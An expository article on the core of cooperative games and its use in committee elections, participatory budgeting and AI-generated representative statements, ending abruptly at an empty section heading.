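# The core of cooperative game theory in AI social choice and cooperative AI

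## What the core is and when it is empty

The core is a concept from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can gain by working together and how they might divide the gain. A coalition is any non-empty group of participants, including a single participant or all of them. A coalition blocks an outcome if it can use what it controls to get another outcome that every member strictly prefers. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition blocks.

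Economists developed the core to study trade, where a coalition controls the goods or money that its members bring. Researchers in computer science and AI have since applied it to electing committees, choosing AI-written statements that represent a population, and forming alliances of machine learners. What a coalition controls depends on the application. In committee elections, for instance, it controls a share of the seats instead of earned value. The version with money is the easiest to calculate with.

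### The definition

A cooperative game with transferable utility consists of a finite set N of players and a function v. For each coalition S, the number v(S) is the sum that the members of S can earn by themselves. "Transferable utility" is the assumption that they can divide this sum among themselves in any way, as they could divide money. An outcome is a list x of payments, one per player, that add up to v(N), the earnings of everybody together. Write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive under x. Then x is in the core when

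x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

This inequality matches the verbal definition. If x(S) were less than v(S), the members of S could leave, earn v(S) together, and each receive their payment under x plus an equal share of the surplus, making them all better off. If x(S) is at least v(S), they cannot all gain by leaving, because payments that made every member better off would total more than v(S).

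Assigning each coalition S a single value v(S) makes sense only if the players outside S cannot stop S from earning that value, as Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games*. The theory also usually assumes that all the players end up working together. This is reasonable when the game is superadditive, meaning that two separate coalitions never lose by merging.

### Origins

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth considered two traders, each with a stock of one good, who could bargain freely. He expected them to end up somewhere on the "contract curve", the set of trades that leave neither worse off than not trading and that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, explained why this curve is the core of the two-person game. The only possible coalitions are each trader alone and the two together, so a wide range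 of bargains is stable. The range narrows as the number of traders grows. A coalition with slightly more traders of one kind than of the other can make exchanges that a matched pair cannot, and in a very large market such coalitions block every outcome except those that competitive prices would produce. Edgeworth saw this, and Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general version in 1963.

The modern definition of the core dates from the 1950s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already used the concept, but *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition. Lloyd Shapley worked on the core in the same years. Gillies's definition required transferable utility. Aumann then studied games without it, and in 1967 Scarf found a general condition under which those games have a non-empty core.

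### Three players and a sum of 100

Suppose three players earn 100 together and nothing alone, and any two of them can earn 60. Players 1 and 2 must then receive at least 60 between them. Since the payments add up to 100, player 3 can receive at most 40. The same limit applies to players 1 and 2 because of the other two pairs, so the core consists of every split in which nobody gets more than 40. The equal split qualifies, and so does 40, 40 and 20. A split of 50, 30 and 20 does not, because players 2 and 3 receive only 50 between them and could leave, earn 60, and divide it 35 and 25.

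If each pair now earns 80, the cap on each player's payment falls to 20. Three payments of at most 20 cannot add up to 100, so the core is empty. Adding the three pair conditions gives the same result. Together they require 240, but each player belongs to two pairs, so the sum counts the total payment of 100 twice and reaches only 200. In a negotiation, any agreement could be undone by another offer. For example, players 1 and 2 would leave an equal split to take 40 each. Player 3, who now has nothing, would offer player 1 a deal worth 50 and keep 30. Player 2 would then have nothing and offer player 3 an even 40.

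The core is empty if a pair can get more than 66⅔, and at exactly 66⅔ it contains only the equal split. Shapley and Shubik analyzed the same games with a total of 3 instead of 100 and drew a rule of thumb about what they called the "fatness" of coalitions, which compares what a middle-sized coalition can promise per head with what the whole group can pay per head. At 80, a pair can promise 40 each, while the full group can pay only 33⅓ each. They added that the comparison is less clear-cut when the players are not alike.

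A lecture by Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, gives a more realistic example. Three hospitals need x-ray machines. A $5 million machine can serve two hospitals, and a $9 million machine can serve all three. Compared with each hospital buying its own small machine, all three together save $6 million and any two save $5 million. However the three divide their $6 million, some pair gets less than $5 million and could save more by breaking away. Total spending would then rise from $9 million to $10 million. The core is therefore empty, which can put the cheapest arrangement at risk even though it could leave every hospital better off than buying alone.

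### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The sum that showed the core is empty at 80 is one case of a general test. Olga Bondareva published the test in 1963, and Shapley arrived at it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

Imagine that each player has one unit of time to spread over coalitions. Give each coalition S a weight w(S) between 0 and 1, the fraction of the time that S is active, and choose the weights so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to exactly 1. A game is balanced if no such timetable earns more than the full group does, that is, if

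the sum of w(S) × v(S) over all coalitions S is at most v(N)

for every permitted choice of weights. The theorem is that a game with transferable utility has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced.

If every pair in the three-player game is active half the time, the weights are valid because each player belongs to two pairs and so has weights that sum to 1. If each pair is worth 80, this timetable yields 3 × ½ × 80 = 120, which is more than the 100 available, so the core is empty. If each pair is worth 60, it yields 90, which is less than 100.

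If x is in the core, we can multiply each condition x(S) ≥ v(S) by w(S) and add the results. Each player's payment has a total weight of 1, so the left side is v(N). The right side is what the timetable earns, so the timetable cannot earn more than v(N). For the converse, Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, uses linear programming, which optimises a sum under linear constraints, to find the smallest total payout that would satisfy every coalition. The core is non-empty exactly when this payout is no larger than v(N). By the duality theorem of linear programming, the payout equals the most that any timetable can earn. With pairs at 80, both numbers are 120. Paying each player 40 would satisfy every pair, but the total is more than v(N).

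A three-player superadditive game has a nonempty core exactly when the values of the three pairs add up to no more than twice v(N). Airiau repeats an example in which the pairs can earn 90, 80 and 70 and the full group can earn 120. The pair values add up to 240, exactly twice 120, so the core contains only the split 50, 40, 30, and it would be empty if the full group earned any less.

In *On Market Games* (1968), Shapley and Shubik considered exchange economies with money in which extra goods bring each trader diminishing returns. They proved that every game arising from such an economy has a non-empty core, as does every smaller game among some of its traders. To see why, suppose traders divide their time among several coalitions, each of which redistributes its members' goods. The full group can pool those goods and give each trader the average of what the coalitions would have provided.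 Under diminishing returns, each trader values that average bundle at least as much as the average value of the separate bundles. The core can be empty under majority rule, however. When three voters divide a prize and any two can take all of it, each pair is worth as much as the whole group, so the core is empty.

Without transferable utility, we must specify every combination of individual payoffs a coalition can reach, because it has no single sum to divide. Scarf's theorem extends balancedness to these games. It shows that the core is non-empty if the full group can achieve any payoffs its members could get by dividing their time among coalitions. The converse holds with transferable utility but fails here, since some unbalanced games also have non-empty cores. Scarf's result matters for voting, where losers usually cannot accept cash from the winners.

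### Living with an empty core

When no split satisfies every coalition, one can still ask how badly the best split falls short. For a number ε, the ε-core contains the payments that add up to v(N) and satisfy

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S smaller than N.

The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which it contains any split. In the game with pairs at 80, an equal split gives each pair 66.7, which is 13.3 short of 80. Every other split leaves some pair further short, because the three pair totals always add up to 200, so if one pair receives more than 66.7, another receives less. The least core therefore contains only the equal split, with ε at 13.3.

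Strass interprets ε as a fine for leaving. A fine of 13.3 on any coalition that leaves would make the equal split stable. An outside sponsor could get the same result with a subsidy, which Strass calls the cost of stability. Here it is 20, the gap between the 120 that would satisfy everyone and the 100 available. For the hospitals, the fine is $1 million and the subsidy is $1.5 million. These two measures can rank games differently. Strass gives two n-player games that both need a subsidy of n − 1, but the fine is (n − 1)/2 in one and less than 1 in the other.

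Small shortfalls may not matter much in practice, because building a coalition takes effort and, as Airiau notes, a player may not find it worthwhile to block an agreement for a tiny gain. There is also reason to expect small shortfalls in large groups. Wooders and Zame (1984), in *Approximate Cores of Large Games*, held that the core is usually empty outside special economic settings and balanced games, but proved that under mild assumptions large games always have non-empty approximate cores. In another of Strass's examples, a sponsor pays $1 to every pair of people who play chess. If the number of people is odd, someone has no partner and the core is empty. An equal split among three people leaves a pair about 17 cents per head below what it could earn, but among 101 people no coalition falls short by more than half a cent per head.

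### Gloves, and the difference between stable and fair

The core is often confused with the Shapley value, which gives each player their average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. Shapley proved in 1953 that it is the only rule with four properties: it divides all of v(N), treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when two games are combined, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two. Unlike the core, which can be empty or contain many divisions, the Shapley value always selects exactly one.

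The two differ in the glove game. One player owns a left glove and two players own a right glove each. A matched pair sells for 1 and an unmatched glove is worth nothing, so a coalition earns the smaller of its numbers of left and right gloves (Wiese, 2010, *Applied cooperative game theory*).

In any core allocation, the left-glove owner and either right-glove owner must together receive the full 1 that they can earn as a pair, which leaves zero for the other right-glove owner. This holds for both pairs, so both right-glove owners get zero and the left-glove owner gets the full 1.

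The Shapley value averages what each player adds on arrival over the six orders in which the players could arrive. The left-glove owner completes a pair unless he arrives first, which happens in four of the six orders, so he gets 2/3. Each right-glove owner completes a pair only when he arrives second, right after the left-glove owner. This happens in one of the six orders, so each gets 1/6. This division is not in the core, because the left-glove owner and one right-glove owner together get 5/6 but could earn 1 on their own.

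A core division can seem grossly unfair. The people who supply right gloves get nothing, even though no pair can be sold without one. The core can also change sharply when one player leaves. Strass describes a market with 100 makers of left shoes and 101 makers of right shoes, each with one shoe, where a pair sells for $10. In the core, the left-shoe makers take the whole $1,000. If one right-shoe maker leaves, the core expands to include every division in which all left shoes earn the same price, between $0 and $10, and each right shoe earns the rest of the $10.

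The usual reply is that game theorists offered the core as a description of which agreements hold, separate from the question of fairness. Aumann wrote of outcomes "from which there is no tendency to move away". Serrano presents the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a norm, though he admits that the distinction may oversimplify. He also reports a bargaining model by Motty Perry and Philip Reny in which anyone may propose a coalition and a division at any moment. If the game and all its smaller games have non-empty cores, and players do not base their choices on past offers, the stable results of that bargaining are exactly the core divisions. In the glove game, whatever one right-glove owner asks for, the other can ask for slightly less.

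This is a good reply, but anyone who defends the core as a prediction cannot also cite membership in the core as proof of fair treatment. That would require a further argument that what each coalition can earn on its own is fairly distributed, and in the glove game that depends on who happens to own which glove. Even the prediction holds only if the two right-glove owners don't form a cartel. If they agreed to sell only together, the left-glove owner would face a single seller, and any split between the two sides would be stable. The core conditions don't account for this possibility because two right gloves earn nothing on their own.

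Some games have a split that is both stable and fair. A game is convex if every player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the Shapley value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of the core's corner points. The three-player game is convex if each pair earns at most 50. When each pair earns exactly 50, the corners are the three splits that give two players 50 each, and their average is the equal split.

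### Why the core is hard to compute

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, and the definition imposes a condition for each. Twenty players mean about a million conditions, and fifty mean more than a quadrillion. Given a table of every coalition's value, a computer can find a core division by linear programming in time that grows moderately with the size of the table, but the table doubles in size with each new player. It is therefore more useful to ask how hard it is to find a core division in games that have a short description and for which v(S) is easy to compute on demand.

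Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, answered this question for one such family. In their example, highways with known incomes join cities, and a coalition of cities earns the income of the highways between its members. One number per highway describes the whole game, and that number is negative if the highway loses money.

The Shapley value is easy to compute here because each city gets half the income of each of its roads. Any coalition S receives v(S) plus half the combined income of the roads that connect S to the other cities. If that combined income is not negative for any S, every coalition gets at least v(S), and the Shapley value is in the core. If it is negative for some S, S and the remaining cities would earn more apart than together, so no division can give both groups at least what they would earn alone. The core is therefore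 empty exactly when the cities can be split into two groups so that the roads between them have a negative total income.

Deng and Papadimitriou proved that detecting such a cut is NP-complete. A fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found one. Recognising an empty core is therefore NP-complete too, as is recognising that a proposed division lies outside the core. Anyone can verify the objection of a named blocking coalition by adding up its roads, but finding that coalition may be impractical. When no road loses money, a standard network flow calculation solves the problem quickly. The least core does not help in general, because finding the smallest workable ε is just as hard in these games. Researchers who apply the least core to machine learning estimate it from a sample of coalitions.

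Deng and Papadimitriou thought computational hardness should count against a solution concept, because people with limited powers of reasoning cannot base a settlement on a test they cannot carry out. But their hardness result concerns the worst case, and it applies to would-be defectors too. A division outside the core may last for years if no one can find the coalition that would gain by leaving, but only until someone finds that coalition with a better algorithm.

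## The core as proportional representation in committees and budgets

An approval election fills k seats from a list of candidates. Each of the n voters approves any number of candidates and prefers committees with more of the candidates they approve. A coalition S may claim |S|/n of the k seats, rather than a sum of money. The quota is n/k, the number of voters who together deserve one seat. A coalition blocks a committee W if it can name a set T of candidates, no larger than its share of the seats, such that every member approves more candidates in T than in W. Haris Aziz, Markus Brill and colleagues introduced this form of the core for approval elections in 2016.

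*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2025) gives an example with six voters and three seats, so the quota is two voters per seat. Two voters approve candidates 2 and 4, two approve 2 and 5, one approves 4 and 5, and one approves 1, 2 and 3. Suppose candidates 1, 3 and 5 win. The two pairs together deserve two seats and could fill them with candidates 2 and 5. The first pair would then have one approved winner instead of none, and the second would have two instead of one, so these four voters block the committee. No coalition blocks the committee of 2, 4 and 5.

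In the games with money, a blocking coalition could leave and earn the value the theory assigns it. Voters who dislike a committee usually cannot leave with a share of its seats, so the core serves here as a standard of fairness and not as a prediction. The objection to the core in the glove game, that the outcome depended on who happened to own which glove, does not apply here because every voter starts with the same fraction of a seat.

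### Weaker guarantees

Researchers who could not show that core committees always exist worked with weaker rules that limit which objections count. With 100 voters and ten seats, for example, the quota is ten voters.

- Justified representation (JR) forbids leaving ten voters without any approved winner when they all approve a common candidate.
- Extended justified representation (EJR) covers larger groups. If 30 voters all approve the same three candidates, at least one of the 30 must have three approved winners, and likewise for other multiples of the quota.
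- Full justified representation (FJR) drops the demand that the group agree on every name. If 30 voters can point to three candidates of whom each member approves at least two, some member must have at least two approved winners.

The core is stronger than FJR because it doesn't set a common target for all members of a group. Each member compares the proposal with their own number of approved winners, so a voter who now has one and a voter who now has five can object together. Any violation of FJR gives a blocking coalition, since every member has fewer approved winners than they would have under the proposal. FJR implies EJR, and EJR implies JR.

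### Where Proportional Approval Voting fails

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) in 1895. For each voter, a committee earns 1 point for the first member the voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The committee with the highest total wins. Because each additional approved member adds fewer points, PAV favours voters who have little representation. It also satisfies extended justified representation (EJR).

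PAV can still select a committee outside the core, as Becker, Greger and Peters showed in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) with an example of four voters and eight seats. Voter 1 approves candidates 1, 2 and 3, voter 2 approves 1, 2 and 4, and voters 3 and 4 both approve 5 to 10. One committee with the highest PAV score consists of candidates 1, 2 and 5 to 10. It gives voters 1 and 2 two approved winners each, and voters 3 and 4 six each. But voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate, so they can claim four of the eight seats. They block the committee because they would each have three approved winners if they filled those seats with candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4.

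PAV gives this committee 7.9 points. It gives the same score to a committee in which candidate 3 replaces candidate 10, and that committee is in the core because voter 1 now has every candidate they approve and no longer joins the objection. In *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, Peters (2025) recalls a result from his earlier work with Piotr Skowron that no rule based only on how many approved winners each voter gets can guarantee the core. A successful rule must also take into account which voters share which winners.

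### Ten years of partial results

Aziz, Brill and colleagues asked whether every election has a committee in the core, and the question stayed open for about ten years. Peters proved in 2025 that such a committee exists when there are at most eight seats or at most 15 candidates. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, May 2026) proves the same for elections with at most seven different ballots. Other researchers proved approximate versions, in which a coalition must be larger than the usual required size by some factor before it can object. They lowered this factor from 16 in 2020 to 3.65 in 2025 and 2 in 2026.

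Berker and colleagues looked for the elections that come closest to having an empty core, an idea they borrowed from the least core. In every case they could compute, the best committee left each objection short of the support it needed by at least 1/(k(k+1)) of the electorate. They proved that no larger margin could hold in all elections, but they did not prove that this one always holds. In September 2026, Fang still needed exact computer checks of thousands of voter types to extend the proof that the core is nonempty from eight seats to nine, in *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026). The general proof appeared that same month.

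### The proof that a core committee always exists

Becker, Greger and Peters imagine that each voter has one unit of money and that a seat costs n/k units, so the voters' money is just enough for k seats. Voters pay towards winners they approve and keep the rest in reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet four conditions:

- Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
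- No voter pays more for any one winner than they keep in reserve.
- The supporters of each losing candidate hold less than n/k in reserve between them.
- Each winner receives at most n/k.

To see why, suppose that every member of a coalition S prefers a set T to the committee. For each candidate in T that a member approves, we charge the member their old payment if the candidate already has a seat, and their full reserve (the money they originally kept back) if the candidate is new. Each member approves more candidates in T than in the committee, so T adds more candidates they approve than it drops. Each added candidate costs the member their full reserve, which is at least as much as they paid for any dropped candidate. The member's bill is therefore at least their old payments plus their reserve, which total 1, so the coalition's bill is at least |S|.

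The same money, counted by candidate, totals less than |T| × n/k, because sitting winners receive at most n/k each and newcomers receive less. So |S| is also below |T| × n/k, and the coalition is too small to claim |T| seats.

In the four-voter example, a seat costs 0.5. Suppose candidate 3 replaces candidate 10 on the committee. Voter 1 can pay 0.2 each for candidates 1 and 2 and 0.3 for candidate 3, and keep 0.3. Voter 2 can pay 0.3 each for candidates 1 and 2, and keep 0.4. Voters 3 and 4 can each pay one sixth for each of their five winners, and keep one sixth. Candidates 1 and 2 each receive exactly 0.5. Candidate 4 loses because its only supporter has 0.4 left, and candidate 10 loses because its supporters have one third left together, so all four conditions hold.

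No such payments exist for the committee that voters 1 and 2 block. Candidates 1 and 2 may receive at most 1 unit in total, so the two voters must keep at least 1 of their 2 units. At least one of them therefore has half a unit or more left, which is enough to buy candidate 3 or candidate 4 without the other voter's money.

PAV always meets the first three conditions if voters split their money evenly, so that a voter with u approved winners pays 1/(u+1) for each and keeps 1/(u+1). Adding a losing candidate to the committee raises the PAV score by exactly the total amount that candidate's supporters have kept. One of the k+1 members must then be removed. A voter who approves t of them contributes 1/t points less if one of those t is removed. Summed over all k+1 members, these losses are at most n, so removing some member lowers the score by at most n/(k+1). If the losing candidate's supporters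 had kept n/k or more in total, this swap would raise the score, which is impossible because PAV's committee already has the highest score.

However, an even split can overcharge voters for popular winners. In the blocked committee, candidates 1 and 2 each receive two thirds of a unit for a seat that costs half a unit. The Method of Equal Shares, a newer rule in which voters buy seats from equal budgets, never overcharges, but voters may spend everything and keep no reserve.

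The 2026 proof allows uneven payments and uses a new measure, harmonic entropy, which is higher when payments are spread more evenly. If a voter divides the unit into d equal shares, counting the reserve as one, the measure equals the PAV score of a voter with d − 1 approved winners. For uneven shares, it is calculated using what Becker and colleagues call the Robin Hood operator, which trims the largest shares to a common level and uses the trimmed money to create one new share at that level. For example, shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become 5/18, 5/18 and 1/6, plus a new share of 5/18. Each step raises harmonic entropy by the size of the largest share before the step. Repeated steps always end in equal shares, so the original value is the score of those equal shares minus the total increase. The split 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 scores about 1.30, compared with 1.5 for three equal shares.

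For each committee, the harmonic entropy rule considers the payments that meet every condition except the one on losing candidates, and finds those with the highest total score. It then picks the committee with the highest total. The condition on losing candidates follows from the same kind of swap as before. A voter's largest share is the reserve, so if a losing candidate's supporters together held n/k or more, adding that candidate would raise the total by at least n/k.

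Before a member is removed, voters spend their reserves on approved winners who have not yet received the full price. At least one of the k+1 members then receives no more than n/(k+1), and Becker and colleagues show that removing this member lowers the total by at most that amount. The removed member's supporters keep the money they paid for the seat as their new reserve. The swap would raise the total by at least n/k − n/(k+1), so the original committee could not have had the highest total.

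GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found both the rule and the proof in a long interactive session. The three researchers had initially asked only for a better approximation. After the model reached a factor of about 2.065, they kept prompting it for improvements and other approaches until it found the entropy method. They also suggested a target stronger than the core, then checked the argument and rewrote it for human readers. The existence theorem has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

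The argument extends to a stricter standard, in which any coalition with more than n/(k+1) voters per proposed seat may object. This also confirms, for every number of seats, the margin that Berker and colleagues observed.

### Finding, checking and choosing a committee

The swap argument also gives an algorithm. It starts with any committee and makes single swaps until none would raise the total by at least a set minimum. The total has an upper limit, so the number of swaps does too. With eight seats, it is at most 391, however many people vote. Linear programs evaluate each swap, and the procedure runs in polynomial time.

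Checking whether a committee that somebody else proposes is in the core is harder. The problem is coNP-complete, so a named objection is easy to verify, but ruling out every objection may be impractical. The four payment conditions hold exactly when a committee satisfies "core+", a stronger property that also excludes fractional objections, in which voters take part to a degree and propose fractions of candidates. Linear programming can test for core+ quickly. If a committee passes, an election office could publish the payments with the result, and anyone could confirm by addition that no coalition has a valid objection. A committee that fails the test may still be in the core.

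A core committee can also be a poor choice. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) describes 1,000 voters filling 20 seats from three lists, A, B and C, of ten candidates each. 500 voters approve lists A and B, 499 approve only A, and one approves all three. Electing A and C is in the core, even though only one voter approves list C. The 500 voters can claim just ten seats, and they already have ten approved winners. If they objected, any list A candidates they kept would have to fill some of those ten seats, even though everyone else approves list A too. The 499 will not join them because every candidate they approve is already elected.

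Electing A and B instead would give each of the 500 voters ten more approved winners and leave everyone else as well off. The core permits the worse committee because every member of a blocking coalition must strictly gain. Skowron proposes a separate condition, a stronger form of EJR, that rules out that committee by sharing the cost of list A among all its supporters.

The harmonic entropy rule never picks such a wasteful committee, because its winners are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other committee is better for some voters and worse for none. But finding the committee with the highest total is NP-hard, and the fast algorithm stops at a committee that single swaps cannot improve much, which may not be Pareto optimal. Dong (2026), in *Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find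 a Pareto optimal committee that also satisfies even JR alone. An initial version of that proof also came from OpenAI's Astra model.

### Budgets with indivisible projects

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money on projects with different costs. A coalition S may propose any set of projects that costs at most |S|/n of the budget. Several cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands use the Method of Equal Shares. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget and repeatedly buys the project with the lowest price per unit of utility for its supporters, until no remaining project has supporters who can pay for it.

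Whether the core can be empty depends on how voters value projects. With additive utilities, each voter assigns a number to every project and adds up the numbers of the funded ones. Some elections of this kind have an empty core, even when the number a voter assigns to each approved project is its cost. The existence proof for committee seats doesn't carry over because it relies on every voter who gains getting at least one more approved candidate. With additive utilities, a voter can gain less than 1, and the bill of a voter with reserve r is only guaranteed to reach 1 − r + r × (gain in utility). For a gain smaller than 1, that can be less than the voter's budget, so the coalition may be able to afford its proposal.

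*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) scales utilities so that no voter values any project at more than 1. It proves that there is always an affordable set of projects for which no coalition can use its share of the budget to raise every member's utility by 1 or more. If a voter's utility is the number of funded projects they approve, every gain is a whole number and so at least 1, which puts the outcome in the exact core. Unequal costs alone therefore do not empty the core, which was still an open question in May 2026.

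For other utilities, the allowance of 1 leaves a small coalition unprotected if its share buys only projects worth less than 1 in total to each member.

Other approximations relax the core by a factor. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) proves that, for general preferences and costs, some outcome can be blocked only by a coalition at least 6.24 times the size its proposal would normally require. For additive utilities, Peters cites a 2022 result that some outcome can be blocked only by a coalition whose members would all get more than 9.27 times their current utility. In *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, Neoh and Teh (2026) give a polynomial-time algorithm for a weaker requirement than the core, FJR up to one project, which works whatever the projects cost.

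### Divisible budgets

The problem is easier when a project can receive any amount of money. Economists have long had the Lindahl equilibrium for this case, which sets a personal price for each voter and each project. For each project, the voters' prices for one unit of spending add up to at most one unit of money. Each voter gets an equal share of the budget, and the prices must make the same allocation the best one that every voter can afford.

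Such an allocation is in the core. If every member of a coalition preferred an alternative, that alternative would cost each of them more than their share of the budget at their personal prices, because otherwise they would have chosen it. Its total cost to the coalition at those prices would therefore exceed the coalition's share. All the voters' prices together add up to no more than the actual cost, so the actual cost would also exceed that share, and the coalition could not afford the alternative. Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that these equilibria exist under general conditions.

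When utility is proportional to spending and projects have no funding limit, maximising Nash welfare, the product of all voters' utilities, gives an equilibrium. Suppose 100 voters share a budget of 100, and 60 want only a park while 40 want only a library. Maximising the sum of utilities would give everything to the park. If the park gets x, the product is x⁶⁰ × (100 − x)⁴⁰, which is largest at x = 60. The park then gets 60 and the library gets 40, matching each group's share of the voters.

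The equilibrium prices follow from the maximum. With budget B, charge voter i for each unit spent on a project

(B/n) × (i's utility from that unit) ÷ (i's total utility).

Each voter then pays exactly B/n for the chosen allocation, and would pay more for any allocation they prefer. When the product is at its maximum, moving a little money between projects cannot increase it, so the prices for each project add up to at most 1. In the example, a park supporter pays 1/60 per unit and a library supporter pays 1/40.

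PAV is similar to this method, but it allocates whole seats. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and PAV's total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows almost like a logarithm.

If projects have funding limits, the prices for a fully funded project can add up to more than 1, and the derivation fails. Equilibria still exist, and Christian Kroer and Dominik Peters recently found a convex program that computes one. The same method covers committees in which candidates may hold fractions of a seat, but rounding those fractions to whole seats can leave a voter with no approved winner. Becker and colleagues' May paper gives an example with six voters, six candidates and three seats. The voters form two groups of three, and each pair within a group approves one candidate whom nobody else approves. If every candidate gets half a seat, each voter has one approved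 seat in total. With three whole seats, two winners must come from the same group, so one voter in that group has two approved winners and a voter in the other group has none. That committee is still in the core, since a single voter can claim only half a seat.

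## Choosing AI-written statements that represent a population

An election starts from a list of candidates, but nobody can list every answer to an open question such as how society should deal with abortion. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes platforms such as Polis and Remesh, where participants write short statements and rate those of others. The statements can then serve as candidates, and the ratings as votes, for choosing a slate, a short list of statements that represents the participants. But the slate can only contain statements that somebody wrote, so it may lack a position that many people would endorse.

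Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, treat every possible statement as a candidate and use a language model for two tasks. The model predicts how a person would rate any statement, based on what they have written about the topic. It also takes a group of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is 1, the statement only has to suit one person perfectly, and if r is the size of the group, it has to suit the least satisfied member as well as possible. The theory assumes that the model does both tasks without error, and the experiments measure how large its errors are.

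In this setting, n/k participants command one place on a slate of k statements. With 100 people and five statements, the quota is 20.

### Building the slate

The process adds one statement per round. In the first round, the model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The 20 people who rate it highest are now represented by it and leave the process. The process repeats with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on, until everyone has a statement.

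The result satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR), a version of the JR rule for committees. A slate satisfies BJR if we can assign each participant to one statement, with equal numbers per statement up to rounding, so that no coalition S can point to a statement a and a rating level θ for which

- S contains at least n/k people,
- every member of S rates a at θ or higher, and
- every member of S rates their assigned statement below θ.

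To see why the process meets this condition, suppose 20 people would all give some statement at least a 5. All 20 are still present at the start of the first round in which any of them leaves, so some statement has a 20th-highest rating of at least 5 in that round. The process chooses the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest, so everyone who leaves in that round gives the chosen statement at least a 5. The first of the 20 to leave therefore cannot join an objection at level 5.

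Suppose three people choose three statements, and two of them share one opinion while the third holds another. JR permits a slate with one statement for the pair and two for the third person. BJR rules out this slate because each statement must be assigned to an equal number of people, so one member of the pair would be assigned a statement they reject.

BJR also counts only the statement assigned to each person, because Fish and colleagues treat a statement as expressing a whole viewpoint. Suppose two people choose two statements. Each has a personal statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and there are two vague statements that both people rate 2. If people added up their ratings, both would prefer the vague pair, which gives each of them 4 instead of 3. BJR requires the two personal statements, which are more informative about what people think.

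The process puts the views of all remaining participants into a single prompt, which is impractical for a national population. If a prompt can include at most an eighth of the participants, the number of requests can grow exponentially in the worst case, where a huge number of small groups each have statements that nobody else likes. Fish and colleagues argue that real opinions have more structure, and prove that a random sample of participants is enough when they do. The sample size needed depends on the number of statements and the complexity of opinions, not on the size of the population.

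### How BJR relates to the core

The committee core, in which voters count all their approved winners, neither implies BJR nor follows from it. Suppose six people choose a slate of four statements. Persons 1 and 2 approve statements A, B and C, person 3 approves A and B, and the other three each approve a statement of their own. A slate of C and the three personal statements satisfies BJR, because only person 3 lacks an approved statement and the quota is 1.5 people. But the slate is not in the committee core, because persons 1, 2 and 3 are entitled to two of the four places and could choose A and B, which would give each of them two approved statements instead of at most one.

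For the other direction, take eight people and four statements. Persons 1 to 4 approve A, and person 1 also approves A′. Persons 5 to 8 approve B, and person 5 also approves B′. Every pair of people also has a statement that only those two approve. The slate A, A′, B, B′ is in the committee core. A coalition of s people can choose at most s/2 statements, and most members need two approved statements to gain, so the new statements must average at least four approvals within the coalition. Only A and B have four supporters, so the coalition would have to include person 1 or person 5. Each of them already has two approved statements and needs three, which raises the required average above four. Yet the slate violates BJR, which assigns two people to each statement. Only one person approves A′ and only one approves B′, so at least one person assigned to each rejects it. Those two people could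 claim a place for the statement that only they approve.

A closer analogue of the core keeps the balanced assignment but drops the common level θ. Any n/k people can object if there is a statement that each of them strictly prefers to the one they were assigned. Fish and colleagues define the balanced unit-demand core as the set of slates to which no such group can object, and show that it can be empty. In their example, six people choose three statements out of six. The first three people rate statements A, B and C as follows.

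| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Persons 4, 5 and 6 rate D, E and F in the same pattern, and everyone gives 0 to the other trio's statements. Only three statements can be chosen, so one trio gets at most one of its own. Suppose the first trio gets only A. Person 2 then has at most 1 and person 3 has 0, but B would give them 2 and 1 respectively. Two people exactly meet the quota, so they block this selection. If B replaces A, persons 3 and 1 object in favour of C, and if C replaces B, persons 1 and 2 object in favour of A.

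BJR avoids this cycle because the objectors must all cross the same level, θ. B would raise person 3 only to 1, so θ can be at most 1, and person 2 already has 1 if assigned to A. The process could choose A for persons 1 and 2 and D for persons 4 and 5. Since no statement pleases both persons 3 and 6, the process might then choose C, which gives person 3 a 2 and person 6 a 0. Persons 5 and 6 would both gain from E, but BJR does not count their objection.

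Person 6 loses protection as a result. Using a common level also relies on the assumption that a rating of 5 means the same thing from one person as from another, which the core does not require.

### The abortion pilot

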